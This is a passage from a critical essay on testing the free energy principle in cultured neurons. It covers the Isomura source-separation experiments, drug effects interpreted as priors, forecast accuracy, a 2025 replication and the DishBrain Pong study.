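The 2022 theory also covers networks that have output neurons, whose activity represents beliefs about decisions, and a chemical signal, which modifies learning after a delay and represents risk. The model of the cultures has neither. It consists of a single layer of neurons with no connections among them.

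### Could any result favour free energy?

Since L and F are the same function, they predict the same activity and learning in every experiment. If a culture's learning departed from the rule, that would be equal evidence against both. So no recording can show that neurons are minimising free energy rather than merely following the rule, just as no voltmeter can show that the river circuit is estimating rather than merely charging.

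A failure to learn wouldn't count against the inferential reading either. Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston appeal to the complete class theorem, which is roughly that any sensible way of making decisions is optimal under some generative model and prior. They conclude that activity and plasticity can be "interpreted, universally, in terms of Bayesian belief updating". *Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence* (2024) adds that arbitrarily chosen neural dynamics correspond to inference under a suboptimal model with biased priors. On this reading, a culture that learned nothing about the sources would still be performing inference, but with biased priors.

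But experiments can distinguish this learning rule from others, and the Bayesian reading helps determine the rule. The activity equation doesn't specify how h depends on the connections. If h were fixed, the same derivation would give dW₁/dt ∝ ⟨xo⟩, and W₁ could never weaken. An ideal observer also learns from electrodes that stay silent, which requires h to fall as W₁ grows. This requirement produces the second term of the rule.

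According to Isomura and colleagues, simple Hebbian rules can't separate mixed sources, so the cultures' success is evidence against those rules. But neuroscientists have proposed many other rules that limit the strength of connections, and the experiment doesn't test the free energy rule against these.

### Drugs as changed priors

If a neuron's threshold encodes its prior, changing how easily the neuron fires should change that prior. Isomura and colleagues gave some cultures bicuculline, which blocks an inhibitory signal between neurons, and others diazepam, which strengthens it. The average response was 3.7 spikes per trial with bicuculline and 2.3 with diazepam, compared with 3.0 in new cultures given neither drug. Both drugs made the neurons significantly less selective for the sources.

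Similarly, a simulated network learned well when its prior probability that each source was on was 0.5, the true value, and poorly when the prior was 0.8 or 0.2. Isomura and colleagues conclude that excitability encodes the prior, and that bicuculline raises the culture's prior probability that the sources are on while diazepam lowers it.

This prediction could have failed, for example if more excitable cultures had learned faster. But a neuron that responds to nearly everything, or to nearly nothing, is unlikely to associate its activity with one source. The simulated network behaves this way whether or not we call its threshold a prior. The label "prior" is also partly a matter of definition, because Isomura and colleagues calculate a culture's prior from its average response in the first ten sessions.

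A prior of 0.8 shouldn't be a problem for an observer who already knows how the electrodes work. It gives odds of 4 to 1, which a single electrode in the example above can outweigh with odds of 7 to 1. The harm in the simulation must therefore happen during learning.

Giving the drugs after training would be a more precise test. If they change only the prior, they should shift the log odds by the same amount for every pattern of pulses. In the example, changing the prior from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise the activity from 0.875 to 0.97 after a pulse and from 0.125 to 0.36 without one. A drug that weakened the connections would have a different effect. But even this test would support the threshold equation as much as it would support the prior.

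### From ten sessions to a hundred

Isomura and colleagues acknowledge that the free energy principle can arguably describe any biological data, so finding a Bayesian description of the cultures proves little. They therefore used the principle to make predictions. They estimated each culture's prior and starting connections from the first ten sessions, then calculated how the culture should change over the next ninety. They report an error of less than 4% for the connections and correct predictions of more than 80% of the responses in session 100.

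Isomura and colleagues calculated the "observed" connection strengths from the neurons' responses, without measuring the connections directly, by assuming that the learning rule had settled at ⟨xo⟩/⟨x⟩. They calculated the predicted strengths from the same formula, using predicted responses instead of real ones. Comparing the two sets of strengths therefore tests the predicted responses a second time, and it couldn't reveal whether the real synapses followed some other rule.

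Errors of 4% are also easier to achieve than they sound. Suppose a group of neurons has an average activity of 0.6 when its source is on and 0.4 when it is off. A forecast that the culture would learn nothing, so that every Ŵ stayed at 0.5, would be wrong by only about 1% on the paper's measure. The same forecast would be wrong by about 5% if the averages were 0.7 and 0.3, and by only 24% even if the neurons followed their source perfectly.

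Isomura and colleagues found a strong correlation between predicted and observed strengths. A forecast that the strengths would stay as they were in session ten might reproduce it, because the same electrodes favour source 1 throughout, although a forecast of no learning couldn't. The paper's main text compares its forecasts with neither. Every session also repeated the same 256 patterns in the same order, so the study didn't test whether the model could predict the response to a new pattern.

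The figure for the responses needs a similar comparison. The paper measures the error as the mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1, so a constant guess of 0.5 can't have an error above 0.25.

### What makes the free energy fall

Isomura and colleagues also calculated the cultures' free energy and found that it fell during training, fastest when the sources weren't mixed. Free energy can be written as complexity minus accuracy, where complexity measures how far the responses depart from the prior and accuracy measures how well they account for the pulses.

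Suppose again that the group's activity averages 0.6 and 0.4, and that training widens the gap to 0.7 and 0.3. If the activity depends only on the source, complexity rises from 0.02 to 0.08 nats per trial. But the gain in accuracy, compared with neurons that ignore the sources, rises from 0.20 to 0.81 nats because 32 electrodes contribute to it. Free energy therefore falls by about 0.55 nats, regardless of what widened the gap. It would rise if responses became more variable without following the sources. The fall is mostly another measure of the neurons' increased selectivity.

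Isomura draws a much broader conclusion. RIKEN, the Japanese institute where he works, quotes him as saying that the results suggest "the free-energy principle is the self-organizing principle of biological neural networks". Da Costa says only that the principle may be falsifiable when applied to a particular class of phenomena. An experiment on the cultures could refute only the network model and its learning rule.

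*System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) describes two three-part networks that make identical predictions from one state but differ in how their parts affect each other. Correctly forecasting a culture's responses likewise does not show how its neurons affect each other.

### The experiment repeated

Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, repeated the training in another Tokyo laboratory, running 27 experiments on 12 cultures with a much denser grid of electrodes. The neurons again became selective for the sources and the calculated free energy fell, so the basic finding doesn't depend on one group's equipment. Complexity and accuracy both rose, but accuracy rose more, as in the example above.

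Mayama and colleagues calculated free energy from the same network model, so their result doesn't test that model against others. They counted spikes up to 300 milliseconds after each pulse, whereas Isomura and colleagues stopped at 30. The responses peaked between 100 and 200 milliseconds, and by then signals could have passed through many neurons in turn. A model with one layer and no connections among its neurons seems a poor description of that activity, even if it is a convenient summary.

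When only one source was on, complexity should have been higher for that source than for the other. It was in 63% of sessions for source 1 and 55% for source 2. The effect was statistically significant but not large.

Mayama and colleagues mainly wanted to compare free energy with integrated information, a measure of how much a system's parts do together beyond what they do separately. Their estimate of integrated information rose early in training and later declined, and it followed complexity much more closely than it followed free energy. They didn't repeat the 2023 study's drug experiments or forecasts, the parts of it that most need an independent check.

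### Neurons that play Pong

The cultures in these experiments couldn't affect their own input. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that let cultures of mouse or human neurons affect their input by connecting them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes signalled the position of the ball, and activity in other parts of the culture moved the paddle up or down. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* cites this experiment in the principle's defence.

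Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to avoid surprising input, unpredictable stimulation should teach them to avoid whatever caused it. They therefore gave the culture four seconds of unpredictable pulses when the paddle missed the ball, and the same brief, predictable burst from all the electrodes when it hit.

Both kinds of culture achieved longer rallies in the last 15 minutes of a session than in the first five. Dishes without cells, a simulated paddle that moved at random, and cultures that received no information about the ball did not improve. The human neurons started worse than the controls, which left the neurons more room to improve, but they finished ahead of the controls.

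In a second set of sessions, some cultures had silence after a miss, and others had no interruption. Only the cultures that received the unpredictable pulses improved significantly over time. This shows that the feedback mattered, but it doesn't show that its unpredictability mattered. The pulses after a miss came five times a second for four seconds, whereas those after a hit came a hundred times a second for a tenth of a second, and either difference might have affected learning. A better control would give some cultures the same four seconds of pulses in a fixed pattern after every miss.

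Kagan and colleagues also measured the entropy of the neurons' activity as a stand-in for surprise. It rose after the unpredictable pulses, as they had predicted. But it was even higher after the silence, which is about as predictable as a stimulus can be, although the ball then restarted in a random direction. They note that the entropy of the culture's activity isn't necessarily tied to the entropy of its input. If it isn't, this measurement can't show whether the neurons reduced the surprisal of their input.

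The loudest objections were to the paper's language. Kagan and colleagues called the cultures sentient, defining sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions". *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), signed by thirty scientists, describes a widespread negative reaction among researchers. In comments published by the Science Media Centre (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the work "super cool" but described the behaviour as simple circuit responses.

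A 2025 follow-up, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, compares the cultures with artificial neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. This comparison can show which system learns from fewer attempts. To test whether the cultures learn by avoiding surprise, experimenters would still have to vary how predictable the feedback is while keeping everything else about it the same.
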